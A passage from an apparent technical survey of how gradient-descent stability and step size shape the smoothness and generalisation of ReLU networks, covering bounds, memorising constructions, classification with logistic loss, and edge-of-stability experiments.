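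A large step size can reduce the sum by shrinking the $a_j$ or by moving the boundaries towards the edge of the data. When Nacson and colleagues fitted 100 random examples with 20 inputs each, the hidden units' biases grew with the step size, which is a sign of the second effect.

They also trained a network with 200 hidden units to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 512 MNIST images, squared error and SGD with batches of 16. Larger step sizes led to flatter minima, smoother functions and higher accuracy on held-out images. These results are consistent with smoothness improving generalisation, but the experiment does not separate smoothness from other effects of a larger step size.

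Stability also limits what a shallow network can learn. Without a stability condition, a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Nacson and colleagues proved that this fails for stable networks with two or more inputs. Their counterexample is a pyramid,

$$p(x)=\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{i=1}^d|x_i|\Big)$$

whose base lies inside the region enclosed by the training inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit creates a crease that runs right across the input space, whereas the pyramid's creases are short. The network can approximate short creases only by making many long ones cancel, and the weighted sum grows without limit as the approximation improves. At any fixed step size, stable networks therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to the pyramid, though the theorem does not give the smallest possible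 error.

A network with two hidden layers can stably learn the pyramid function, which a network with one hidden layer cannot. This is an example of depth separation. In the deeper network, the first hidden layer computes each $|x_i|$ as $\max(0,x_i)+\max(0,-x_i)$, and the second sums these values and sets the output to zero outside the pyramid's base. Gradient descent converged to this solution at a suitable fixed step size.

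Stable networks can approximate sufficiently smooth functions without the extra layer. For an odd number of inputs $d$, Nacson and colleagues considered functions that fit the training data and whose derivatives up to order $d+1$ have finite weighted integrals. For each such function, there is a fixed step size at which stable networks with one hidden layer can approximate it as closely as desired. The more inputs there are, the smoother the function has to be.

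### Noisy labels

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot settle on an exact fit to noisy labels once there are enough data. In their example, the inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Neighbouring labels differ by roughly $\sigma$ across a gap of order $1/N$, so the slope has to change by about $\sigma N$ at the majority of the $N$ inputs. The weighted integral is therefore of order $\sigma N^2$. Keeping such a fit stable would require cutting the step size about fourfold each time the amount of data doubled.

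They then dropped the assumption of an exact fit, so the Hessian's further term, which involves the prediction errors, no longer vanishes. For inputs between $-x_{\max}$ and $x_{\max}$, with $x_{\max}\ge1$, they bounded this term using the training loss $L$ and obtained

$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\le\frac1\eta-\frac12+x_{\max}\sqrt{2L}$$

If $x_{\max}=1$ and the remaining errors have a root mean square of 0.5, the new term adds only 0.5 to the limit, which is 9.5 at $\eta=0.1$. The bound holds wherever the loss is twice differentiable and the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, even if the run has not reached a minimum. With a small correction, it also covers runs at the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers slightly above $2/\eta$.

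Qiao and colleagues derived two guarantees from this bound. Both hold only on an interval where $g$ stays above a fixed positive value. With enough uniformly distributed inputs, this interval can be the middle two-thirds of the input range.

The first guarantee requires independent examples, bounded labels and a bounded learned function. Under these conditions, the generalisation gap within the interval shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-2/5}$, up to logarithmic factors.

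The second concerns the mean squared distance from the true function, measured at the training inputs in the interval. It requires the following conditions:

- The labels equal the true function plus independent Gaussian noise.
- The true function is bounded, and its slope changes by a limited total amount.
- The network's weights are bounded.
- The network's training error is no higher than the true function's, both overall and within the interval.

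The error then falls at least as fast as $N^{-4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. No method can guarantee a faster rate for true functions of this kind. Kernel methods, whose predictions are linear in the labels, cannot guarantee better than $N^{-2/3}$.

Leaving out the edges makes a large difference. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole range, assuming uniformly distributed inputs and a true function that satisfies a similar weighted bound. The table shows how much the error falls at each rate with ten times the data.

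| Range of inputs | Method | Rate | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | stable minima, guaranteed | $N^{-4/5}$ | 6.3-fold |
| Interior | kernel methods, best possible guarantee | $N^{-2/3}$ | 4.6-fold |
| Whole range | any method, best possible guarantee | $N^{-1/2}$ | 3.2-fold |
| Whole range | stable minima, guaranteed | $N^{-4/11}$ | 2.3-fold |

Liang and colleagues also extended the noisy-label bound to networks with many inputs, where the guaranteed rates are much slower. The argument does not directly apply to the logistic loss studied in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025).

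In experiments by Qiao and colleagues, gradient descent reached a stable solution with a low enough training error over a wide range of step sizes, though their theorems do not guarantee this. They fitted 30 noisy observations of a tent-shaped function using a network with 100 hidden units. A step size of 0.4 gave a function with few bends, while much smaller steps gave functions that followed the noise. At large step sizes, most of the bends were outside the range of the data. The error against the true function was lowest at intermediate step sizes, because very large steps also exclude functions that bend enough to fit the tent.

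### Smoothness in deeper networks

The results above apply to one hidden layer. Ma and Ying use a looser connection that exists in almost any network, because the first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$. Let $h$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the product $W_1x$. The gradient with respect to the input is then $W_1^\top h$, and the gradient with respect to $W_1$ is $hx^\top$. Both contain $h$, so an output that changes little with the first-layer weights also changes little with the input. At an interpolating minimum under squared error,

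$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|^2\le\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\operatorname{tr}H$$

where $\|W_1\|$ is the largest factor by which $W_1$ can stretch a vector.

Wu and Su proved that the trace of the Hessian is at most $2/\eta$ at a minimum that is stable for single-example SGD. If every input has length at least 10, $\|W_1\|=2.27$ and $\eta=0.1$, the learned function's mean squared slope at the training inputs is at most about 1. Stability under gradient descent limits only the largest of up to $N$ non-zero eigenvalues, so the resulting bound can be $N$ times weaker.

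Rescaling the layers can make $\|W_1\|$ arbitrarily large, which would make the bound useless, but Ma and Ying argue that training tends to keep the layers balanced. In a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, $\|W_1\|$ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over 20,000 iterations and then barely changed over the next 30,000. In this network and in a deeper one trained on CIFAR-10, solutions with small gradients in the parameters also had small gradients in the inputs. Training with large steps and small batches tended to make both gradients small.

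A gentle slope at the training inputs helps on new data only if the new inputs lie nearby. The generalisation theorem by Ma and Ying therefore assumes that a new input lies within a distance $\delta$ of some training input, except with probability $\varepsilon$. It also assumes stability of order $k$, outputs and targets bounded by $M$, a target function with bounded slope, and parameter gradients that do not grow sharply near the solution. The test error is then at most of order

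$$N^{1/k}\,\delta^2+\varepsilon M^2$$

with constants that depend on the network, step size and batch size. If the data fill a region of dimension $m$, the distance to the nearest training input shrinks roughly like $N^{-1/m}$, so the first term vanishes with more data only when $m<2k$. For mean-square stability, where $k=2$, that means fewer than four dimensions. Higher orders allow more dimensions, but they are harder to satisfy.

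### Why SGD can generalise where gradient descent does not

Wu and Su obtained bounds that work with many inputs by making stronger assumptions about the data. They first studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no biases, and inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. Without biases, every unit's boundary passes through the centre of the sphere, so each unit is active on about half of the inputs rather than on only a few at the edge. Stability then bounds the path norm, which is the sum of the $|a_j|$ without the weight $g$. Up to constant factors, the path norm is at most $1/\eta$ under gradient descent and $1/(\eta\sqrt d)$ under single-example SGD.

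For noise-free labels between −1 and 1, an exact fit and at least about $d^2$ training examples, the test error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta^2N}\ \text{ for SGD},\qquad\frac{d}{\eta^2N}\ \text{ for gradient descent}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The two bounds become equal if gradient descent uses steps $\sqrt d$ times larger. Wu and Su compared the methods at matched step sizes, with 100 inputs and 300 examples, which is far fewer than the theorem requires. Larger steps improved both methods, but SGD still had the lower test error. This was true even at very large step sizes, where its path norm was higher, so stability cannot be the whole explanation.

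The difference is clearer in a diagonal linear network, which predicts

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^da_jb_jx_j$$

This is a linear model with coefficients $\beta_j=a_jb_j$, each the product of two weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, and there are enough examples, each pair of weights contributes an eigenvalue of about $a_j^2+b_j^2$ to the Hessian, as in the earlier model with two weights. Since $a_j^2+b_j^2\ge2|\beta_j|$, the limits of $2/\eta$ on the sharpness and the trace require approximately

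$$\max_j|\beta_j|\le\frac1\eta\ \text{ for gradient descent},\qquad\sum_j|\beta_j|\le\frac1\eta\ \text{ for single-example SGD}$$

A limit on the largest coefficient does little to prevent overfitting, because a model can still use every input. Suppose a model has 1,000 standard normal inputs and 300 training examples, and the true coefficients are 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the rest. We can add a vector with entries of typical size 1 to the true coefficients without changing any training prediction. The resulting model has a mean squared test error of about 1,000, compared with 3 for a model that always predicts zero.

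With balanced weights, this solution has sharpness below 100, so it is stable under gradient descent at $\eta=0.01$, where the limit is 200. Its trace is about 1,600, eight times the limit for SGD. This example is useful because Wu and Su proved that sharpness matches the largest $a_j^2+b_j^2$ only when there are at least about $d$ examples. With that many examples, the data already determine the coefficients of an exact fit. Their result for the trace needs only about $\log d$ examples.

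For SGD, Wu and Su also proved a bound on test error. It assumes inputs drawn uniformly from $[-1,1]^d$, labels from an exact linear rule with coefficients $\beta^*$, batches of one example, and a linearly stable global minimum. With at least about $\log d$ examples, the test error is at most of order

$$\frac{\left(\|\beta^*\|_1+1/\eta\right)^2}{N}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\|\beta^*\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute true coefficients. The number of inputs appears only through its logarithm.

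In their experiment with 1,000 inputs, 300 examples and three non-zero true coefficients, they used large initial weights to exclude the known benefits of starting near zero. Increasing the step size substantially reduced both the trace and the test error under SGD, but barely changed the sharpness or the test error under gradient descent.

SGD's advantage depends on the inputs having mean zero. Wu and Su note that Nacson and others had already shown that gradient descent controls the sum of the coefficients when every input has a non-zero mean. The average-gradient argument from the one-input network explains why. If input $j$ has mean $\mu_j$, the sharpness is at least $\sum_j\mu_j^2(a_j^2+b_j^2)$, which involves all the coefficients rather than only the largest. With every mean equal to 1, stability under gradient descent requires $\sum_j|\beta_j|\le1/\eta$. Subtracting the mean from each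 input, a common step in preparing data, removes this constraint.

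## Where stability does not guarantee generalisation

With one input variable, a stable network can bend freely only near the two ends of the data, so most new points fall where the bounds are strong. With many input variables, most of the data lie near the edge, where the bounds are weak. If data fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, the share within 0.1 of the surface is 10% in one dimension, 65% in 10 and 99.5% in 50. The bounds must also hold for every stable solution, so a single one that generalises badly is enough to weaken them, whether or not training would reach it.

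### Neurons that fire on few examples

Liang and colleagues studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, hidden biases, squared error and noisy labels. As in the earlier bounds, stability limits the sum of $|a_j|\,g(u_j,t_j)$ over the hidden units, where $|a_j|$ measures the size of a unit's weights and $g$ depends on where its boundary lies. If the inputs are uniform in the unit ball, a boundary at distance $1-\varepsilon$ from the centre cuts off a cap that holds a share of the data proportional to $\varepsilon^{(d+1)/2}$. The weight $g$ contains the square of this share, multiplied by the average distance from the boundary to the data in the cap, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Therefore

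$$g\propto\varepsilon^{d+2}$$

Moving a boundary from $\varepsilon=0.2$ to $\varepsilon=0.1$ lowers its weight about 8-fold with one input and about 4,000-fold with ten.

A network can therefore meet the stability limit by keeping its weights small, or by having each unit fire on very few examples. Liang and colleagues call the second case neural shattering, because the boundaries cut the dataset into small pieces. Suppose a unit fires on one example out of $N$ and raises the output there by $h$. Its term in the sum is at most $\sqrt2\,h/N^2$. A network with a separate unit for each of 1,000 examples can fit any noise in the labels, yet if $h=1$ the sum is at most 0.0014, well below the limit of 9.5 at $\eta=0.1$.

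A single unit can isolate any example at a corner of the region that the data enclose. With one-dimensional inputs, only the leftmost and rightmost examples are at corners, but in high dimensions nearly every example is, unless the dataset is enormous.

### How the guarantee weakens with dimension

For inputs drawn uniformly from the $d$-dimensional unit ball, bounded labels and a bounded learned function, Liang and colleagues proved that the generalisation gap of every stable solution shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/(2d+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of training examples. They also proved that no bound covering all stable solutions can shrink faster than $N^{-2/(d+1)}$. The exact rate is unknown, but both exponents approach zero as $d$ grows. For networks with small weights, such as those trained with weight decay, the gap shrinks at a rate of about $N^{-1/4}$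 in any input dimension.

The table converts these rates into the factor by which the dataset must grow to halve the gap.

| Inputs | Stable solutions, fastest possible guarantee | Stable solutions, proven guarantee | Small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 4,096 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 4 million | 16 |
| 20 | 1,400 | 4 trillion | 16 |

The proof of the lower bound constructs functions that satisfy the stability condition but cannot be identified from data. For a small number $\varepsilon$, it places about $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ disjoint caps around the ball, each $\varepsilon$ wide and $\varepsilon^2$ deep. Each cap has one unit that is active only there and reaches a height of 1 or −1. Each unit adds about $\varepsilon^{2d+2}$ to the weighted sum, so together they add only about $\varepsilon^{d+3}$. With ten inputs ($d=10$) and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constant factors, there are a billion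 caps and their total contribution is $10^{-13}$.

Each cap contains a fraction of about $\varepsilon^{d+1}$ of the data. With $N\approx\varepsilon^{-(d+1)}$ examples, it contains about one noisy label, which is not enough to determine the sign of the cap's unit. The caps together fill about $\varepsilon^2$ of the ball, so guessing the signs gives a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2=N^{-2/(d+1)}$.

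### Gradient descent finds shattered solutions

Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks, although this construction concerns only the worst stable solution. They took 512 examples with ten inputs and a linear true function, added noise of variance 1 to the labels, and trained a network with 2,048 hidden units at a step size of 0.9. The sharpness hovered around $2/\eta\approx2.2$. Each unit fired on at most about 10% of the examples, but its weights stayed large. The mean squared error against the true function was about 1.1, close to the 1 that comes from memorising every label. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055.

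The noise in this test was strong. The true function has a variance of only 1/12 over the ball, so always predicting zero would give an error of 0.083. The stable network's error was about 13 times that, and the network trained with weight decay did only moderately better than predicting zero.

A second experiment varied the number of examples from 32 to 512 and the number of inputs from one to five. With five inputs, the error under plain gradient descent fell roughly as $N^{-0.1}$, so 16 times as much data reduced it by only about 24%. With weight decay, the error fell faster than $N^{-0.5}$, so the same increase in data reduced it by more than 75%.

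Larger steps did not solve the problem. With five inputs, they made more units fire on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the units that stayed active grew larger. In one set of runs, large steps gave worse results than small ones.

### Why Wu and Su's bound is more favourable

Wu and Su's bound for gradient descent grows only linearly with the number of inputs. It assumes noise-free labels and an exact fit, but the most important difference is that their hidden units have no biases. A unit without a bias is active on about half of the data, so it cannot isolate a single example.

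Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that biases matter. For uniform inputs on a sphere, they obtain a rate of about $N^{-1/4}$ when the hidden units have no biases, but no useful guarantee when the units have biases.

### Data that a network can shatter

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues use "data shatterability" to mean how easily the boundaries of ReLU units can divide a dataset into many small regions. They measure how central a point is by its half-space depth, the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat boundary through that point. The centre of a uniform ball has depth ½, and a point on its surface has depth 0.

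A unit that bends the function at a point of depth $T$ must fire on at least a share $T$ of the data, so stability limits its weights. At shallow points there may be almost no limit. The resulting bound treats the two regions separately:

$$\text{gap}\lesssim\Pr(\text{depth}<T)+g_{\min}(T)^{-\frac{d}{2d+3}}\,N^{-\frac{d+3}{4d+6}}$$

Here $g_{\min}(T)$ is the lowest weight of any boundary that crosses the region of depth $T$ or more. Raising $T$ shrinks the second term but counts more of the data as lost.

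To vary shatterability, they used ball-shaped distributions in which the share of data within $\varepsilon$ of the surface is $\varepsilon^\alpha$. No guarantee based on the weighted sum can improve faster than $N^{-2\alpha/(d-1+2\alpha)}$. With five inputs, ten times the data can reduce the guaranteed gap by at most about 81% when $\alpha=5$, but only by about 10% when $\alpha=0.1$, where most of the data lie near the surface. In their experiments, the error also fell more slowly for smaller $\alpha$.

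The extreme case is data on a sphere, where a flat boundary can isolate every example. Give each example its own unit with an outgoing weight of 1 or −1, and set the unit's output on that example to $|y_i|$. On a sphere of radius 1, the squared gradient for that unit's weights is $y_i^2+2$. The units share no examples, so if no label exceeds $D$ in size,

$$\text{sharpness}\le1+\frac{D^2+2}{N}$$

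With 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, the sharpness of this exact fit is at most 1.003, of which 1 comes from the output bias. The fit is therefore stable under gradient descent at any step size up to 1.99, even if the labels are random. The memorising units contribute less curvature as the number of examples grows.

Data on a few lines are much harder to shatter, even in a space with many dimensions. A unit's boundary crosses a line at a single point, so along each line the network behaves like a network with one input and cannot use a single unit to isolate an example in the middle. For a mixture of uniform distributions on $m$-dimensional balls, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues proved that the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/(2m+4)}$. The exponent does not depend on $d$, but the constants can, and the bound worsens as the number of balls grows.

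The training results again agreed with the theory. With 50 inputs and noise of variance 1, a network trained on a sphere quickly memorised the labels and had an error of 1.02 against the true function. Most of its units fired on less than 10% of the data. With the same training settings on a union of 20 lines, many units fired on 10% to 40% of the data, and the error was 0.07. Real data can show a similar effect without lying exactly on such a structure. With labels generated by the same function, gradient descent soon fitted the noise on 30,000 Gaussian inputs, but on MNIST images it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps.

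### When the flattest solution memorises

Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that even the flattest solutions can memorise, so using a larger step size to exclude all the others does not solve the problem. In their example, each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The inputs are corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, and they all lie on a sphere.

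Harwani's memorising network, described earlier, solves this task with one unit per training example and outputs zero for every other corner. Its Hessian trace is

$$r^2+\frac{d+1}{r^2}$$

where $r$ sets the scale of the incoming weights. The lowest value is $2\sqrt{d+1}$, at $r^2=\sqrt{d+1}$. No network of this type that fits the data exactly can have a lower trace. A unit that contributes $o$ to the output on an example has a squared gradient of at least $2|o|\sqrt{d+1}$ there, and the contributions must add up to 1 or −1.

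With 30 inputs, the smallest Hessian trace of any exact fit is 11.1. Single-example SGD is mean-square stable only if the trace is at most $2/\eta$, so no exact fit is stable when the step size $\eta$ exceeds 0.18. At every smaller step size, the memorising network is stable, because each step changes only the unit for the example drawn. Therefore, no step size makes the memorising network unstable without also making every solution that has learned the rule unstable.

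Wen and colleagues also trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, one example at a time, to see which solutions it reached. They compared networks with and without hidden biases, and two with simplified normalisation. Their version of batch normalisation divides each unit's output by its root mean square over the training set. Their layer normalisation divides the hidden outputs for each example by the length of the vector they form.

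| Network with one hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did training find one that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden biases | yes, with enough data | yes |
| Hidden biases | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes, for suitable training sets | yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

With hidden biases, at least one of the flattest solutions failed to generalise, and so did the solution that training found. With layer normalisation, some of the flattest solutions also generalise poorly, but training found one that generalises well, so something other than flatness must explain why.

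Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, argue that this counterexample depends on discrete inputs. They conclude that, for Gaussian inputs and little label noise, exact fits with nearly the lowest possible trace generalise, with or without hidden biases. With biases, however, the memorising construction also works for Gaussian data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each, an example lies about 10 from the origin, while the others reach only about 5 in its direction. A unit that points towards it and switches on at 6.5 fires on that example alone, so a network of such units again has the lowest possible trace. Their conclusion is more plausible without biases, because a unit then cannot isolate an example once there are clearly more than twice as many examples as inputs per example.

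### Vanishing curvature in classification

Classifiers usually train on logistic loss, or on cross-entropy, its version for several classes. With labels of 1 and −1, the logistic loss on an example is $\ln(1+e^{-yf})$. If the network gives the correct answer with an output of size $\gamma$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output is

$$\Gamma(\gamma)=\frac{e^{-\gamma}}{(1+e^{-\gamma})^2}$$

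The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin $\gamma$ is 0.25 at $\gamma=0$, 0.0066 at $\gamma=5$ and 0.000045 at $\gamma=10$. A confident network can therefore have almost no curvature, whether or not its confidence is justified on new data.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves that under cross-entropy, the sharpness tends to zero as the predicted probabilities approach the labels, provided the network's derivatives stay bounded. It can therefore be far below $2/\eta$ late in training. *Flatland* (2026) points out that under squared error with $K$ classes, the sharpness cannot tend to zero, because the output biases alone keep it at $2/K$ or more.

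In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) turn this into a counterexample. They take $N$ equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and any set of labels, including random ones. A network with one hidden layer can output $\gamma y_i$ at every input with a sharpness of at most order

$$(N^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}$$

The factor $N^2$ comes from the sharp bends needed to fit random labels. Those bends made such fits unstable under squared error, but here the exponential outweighs the $N^2$ factor. With 100 inputs and ignoring constants, raising $\gamma$ from 10 to 20 lowers the bound from about 4.5 to 0.0004. So for any fixed step size $\eta$, some solution fits all the noise and has sharpness below $2/\eta$.

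The network is uncertain at an input if its output there is at most $\gamma$ in absolute value. Flatness still limits how much the function bends between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain training inputs. If $n_\gamma$ of the $N$ training inputs are uncertain, the limit on the weighted sum of bends contains the factor $N/(n_\gamma\Gamma(\gamma))$. When all of them are uncertain, this factor is about 5 for $\gamma=1$ and 150 for $\gamma=5$. The limit does not apply if the network is confident at every training input.

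Qiao and Wang obtain a guarantee by assuming that the network's excess loss over the true function already tends to zero with more data, however slowly. This implies that the network's predictions are uncertain in roughly the same places as the true function's. Within that region, if outputs are bounded and the training loss is no higher than the true function's, the excess loss falls at least as fast as $N^{-2/5}$, up to logarithmic factors.

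The flat overfitting solutions in this case are a worst-case failure. Qiao and Wang trained networks with 400 hidden units on 80, 160 or 400 examples with noisy labels. Gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to such solutions, especially with more examples, but they do not prove that gradient descent always avoids them.

Their own bound suggests a reason. A network that fits random labels would normally pass through outputs near ±1, where its prediction for every input is still uncertain, before reaching ±20. With $N=100$ inputs, the bound implies a sharpness of more than 100 near ±1, and this minimum roughly quadruples when $N$ doubles. At $\eta=0.1$, gradient descent is stable only up to a sharpness of 20, so it cannot easily cross this sharp region to reach the flat one.

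Later work on large steps shows that gradient descent can favour a particular classifier for reasons other than the stability limit. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with two hidden units and three examples at −1, 0 and 1, where the middle one has the opposite label. The loss has no minimum at finite weights, and the sharpness can exceed $2/\eta$ during training. As long as the run stays in the region that contains all the correct classifiers, the loss eventually falls as $5/(\eta t)$, and the boundaries between the classes approach −½ and ½, which are as far as possible from the examples. This solution is the maximum-margin classifier. The step size affects how fast the run approaches it, but not which classifier the run approaches.

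However, training stops after a finite time, when the step size can still matter. In *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) studied linear classifiers on linearly separable data. Large steps left a persistent component of the weights perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction, and increased that component for some arrangements of the data. A run that reaches a low loss quickly may therefore stop far from the maximum-margin boundary.

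## Experiments at and beyond the stability limit

The most informative way to test whether stability matters for the solution that a practical network reaches is to change the step size, or something else that moves the stability limit, while keeping the rest of training as fixed as possible. Theorems about all stable solutions cannot answer this question. Comparing finished networks is not enough either, because the step size affects sharpness, training speed and test error together.

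### Crossing the limit on purpose

In *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, Wang and Roberts (2024) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent at step sizes ranging from well below the stability limit up to the point of divergence. They stopped each run only when it classified more than 99.99% of the training images correctly, so differences in test accuracy between runs are also differences in the generalisation gap. They trained 235 fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and 120 small VGG networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with five initialisations per step size.

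On both tasks, average accuracy was roughly flat while training was stable, improved sharply once the step size passed the stability limit, and fell at very large step sizes. The gain was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST.

Stable runs follow nearly the same path at every step size, as noted earlier, so any benefit of larger steps, whatever its cause, can only start where the paths separate. A benefit that starts there therefore does not show that instability itself improves generalisation. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) places that point at $2/s$, where $s$ is the sharpness of the solution that infinitely small steps would reach. Beyond it, larger steps lower the sharpness but increase the norm of the weights, and theorists link both properties to generalisation. In some of the paper's experiments, test error was lowest at an intermediate step size.

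Wang and Roberts also trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a fixed set of 500,000 cropped and flipped versions of them. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent.

| Network and data | η = 0.1 | η = 0.4 | η = 1.6 | η = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 50,000 images | 67.09 | 70.53 | 72.70 | 73.56 |
| VGG19, 500,000 images | 78.12 | 81.73 | 84.01 | 84.07 |
| ResNet-20, 500,000 images | 83.66 | 86.06 | 86.95 | 87.32 |

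Training diverged at a step size of 6.4. Calculating the stability limit would have taken too much compute for these larger runs, so their results show that bigger steps helped but not where the limit was.

### Rotating sharp directions

Wang and Roberts propose that instability helps by rotating the sharp directions, which are the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Their simplest model has two weights and the loss $L=(ab)^2$. In this model, unstable steps turn the sharpest direction away from the more sensitive weight, while stable steps bring it closer. At $a=-0.1$, $b=10$, the more sensitive weight is $a$, and the sharpness is about 200, so the limit on the step size $\eta$ is 0.01. The top eigenvector lies 1.15° from the $a$ axis. A step with $\eta=0.009$ reduces $|a|$ to 0.08 and the angle to 0.92°, while a step with $\eta=0.011$ increases $|a|$ to 0.12 and the angle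 to 1.37°.

The top eigenvectors also rotated in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, gradually turning away from their earlier directions as the loss climbed towards a spike. When Wang and Roberts cut the step size to a fifth before the spike had resolved, the rotation reversed immediately. This is good evidence that instability causes the rotation. They conjecture that the rotation then leads training to flatter regions. Their model recovers smoothly, by shrinking the product $ab$, whereas real networks recover abruptly.

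They also looked for a lasting effect on the surrounding landscape by switching runs from a large step size to a small one and letting the sharpness rise. Runs with a longer large-step phase ended with lower sharpness. For most of the VGG networks on 5,000 images, they also had higher validation accuracy. All the runs finished with the same small step size, and so the same stability limit, which means the difference in accuracy must come from earlier in training.

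The lower sharpness may simply be because a late switch leaves less training in which sharpness can rise. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that cutting the step size after runs had effectively converged did not restart the rise in batch sharpness.

The timing of the switch to small steps also affected accuracy. On the 500,000-image dataset, switching ResNet-20 at 90% training accuracy reduced accuracy by 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points compared with keeping the large step size, while switching at 98% reduced it by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

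### Does lower sharpness explain the benefit of large steps?

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, changed sharpness in several ways to test whether low sharpness is the reason large steps help. If it is, test accuracy should improve whenever sharpness falls, whichever setting caused the fall. Their main experiments used VGG11 networks on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the current batch. The dropout experiments, in which training randomly switches off hidden units, used a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST. Every run stopped at 99% training accuracy.

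| Change to training | Sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger steps, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Larger steps, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Steps and small batches enlarged in proportion | falls | about the same |
| Stronger sharpness-aware minimisation, small batches | falls | rises |
| Stronger sharpness-aware minimisation, large batches | falls | does not rise, sometimes drops |
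| Very high dropout | falls | drops |
| Batch normalisation added | similar at most step sizes | higher with large steps, lower with small ones |

The third row shows the clearest case. Training with batches of 100 and a step size of 0.005 gave about the same test accuracy as batches of 500 and a step size of 0.025, but the larger steps led to lower sharpness. Kaur and colleagues also compared small-batch and large-batch runs that happened to end with similar sharpness, and the small-batch runs had much better test accuracy. This comparison comes close to holding sharpness fixed, although they matched the runs after training rather than controlling sharpness during it.

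These interventions rule out the largest eigenvalue as a general explanation for test accuracy. They do not rule out other curvature measures, such as the trace, which Kaur and colleagues did not test. Because the bounds for single-example SGD limit the trace, it would be informative to measure the trace when step size and batch size are scaled proportionally.

Normalisation may explain why Wang and Roberts found gains using the full dataset despite the plateau with batches of 5,000. Their VGG networks used a form of batch normalisation, and Kaur and colleagues found that large steps do help in large-batch training when batch normalisation is present. Wang and Roberts doubt that sharpness is causal. In a preliminary test that fixed the step size and varied only the initial weights, sharpness did not always distinguish better networks from worse ones.

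Low sharpness can also accompany poor training. In a single-seed CIFAR-10 sweep in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered test accuracy from 80.7% to 60.9%, while the paper's own sharpness measure kept falling. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to unstable training.

### Training that never settles

With a constant step size, SGD may keep moving indefinitely, leaving no final minimum whose curvature could be measured. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* therefore studies the set of points that the optimiser keeps visiting, called the random attractor. This is the set that runs have approached by the present if they started far in the past, from every point of a bounded region, all using the same endless sequence of random batches. The theory bounds the largest generalisation gap anywhere on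 the attractor.

An attractor can be much thinner than the space around it. Near a given point, one update stretches some directions and shrinks others. Let $r_k$ be the logarithm of the $k$-th largest stretching factor, taking the largest value over the attractor and averaging over batches. For full-batch gradient descent at a single point, the factors are $|1-\eta\lambda_i|$. If $j$ is the largest number of leading rates whose sum is still at least zero, the sharpness dimension is

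$$D=j+\frac{r_1+\dots+r_j}{|r_{j+1}|}$$

For example, at $\eta=0.1$, curvatures of 22.2, 0.95 and 3.3 give rates of about 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. The first two add up to 0.1 and all three to −0.3, so $D=2+0.1/0.4=2.25$. A small area spanned by the first two directions grows, but a small volume in all three shrinks, so the attractor cannot fill the three-dimensional space.

With high probability, for small enough $\delta$, the theorem bounds the gap by

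$$2G\delta+4M\sqrt{\frac{D\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}+\text{terms of order }\frac{1+I}{\sqrt N}$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss, $G$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $I$ measures how strongly the attractor depends on the particular training set. The proof covers the attractor with small balls. A set of lower dimension needs fewer balls, so there are fewer distinct solutions for which the training loss could be misleading. A second version replaces $I$ with an assumption that the attractor changes little when the data change.

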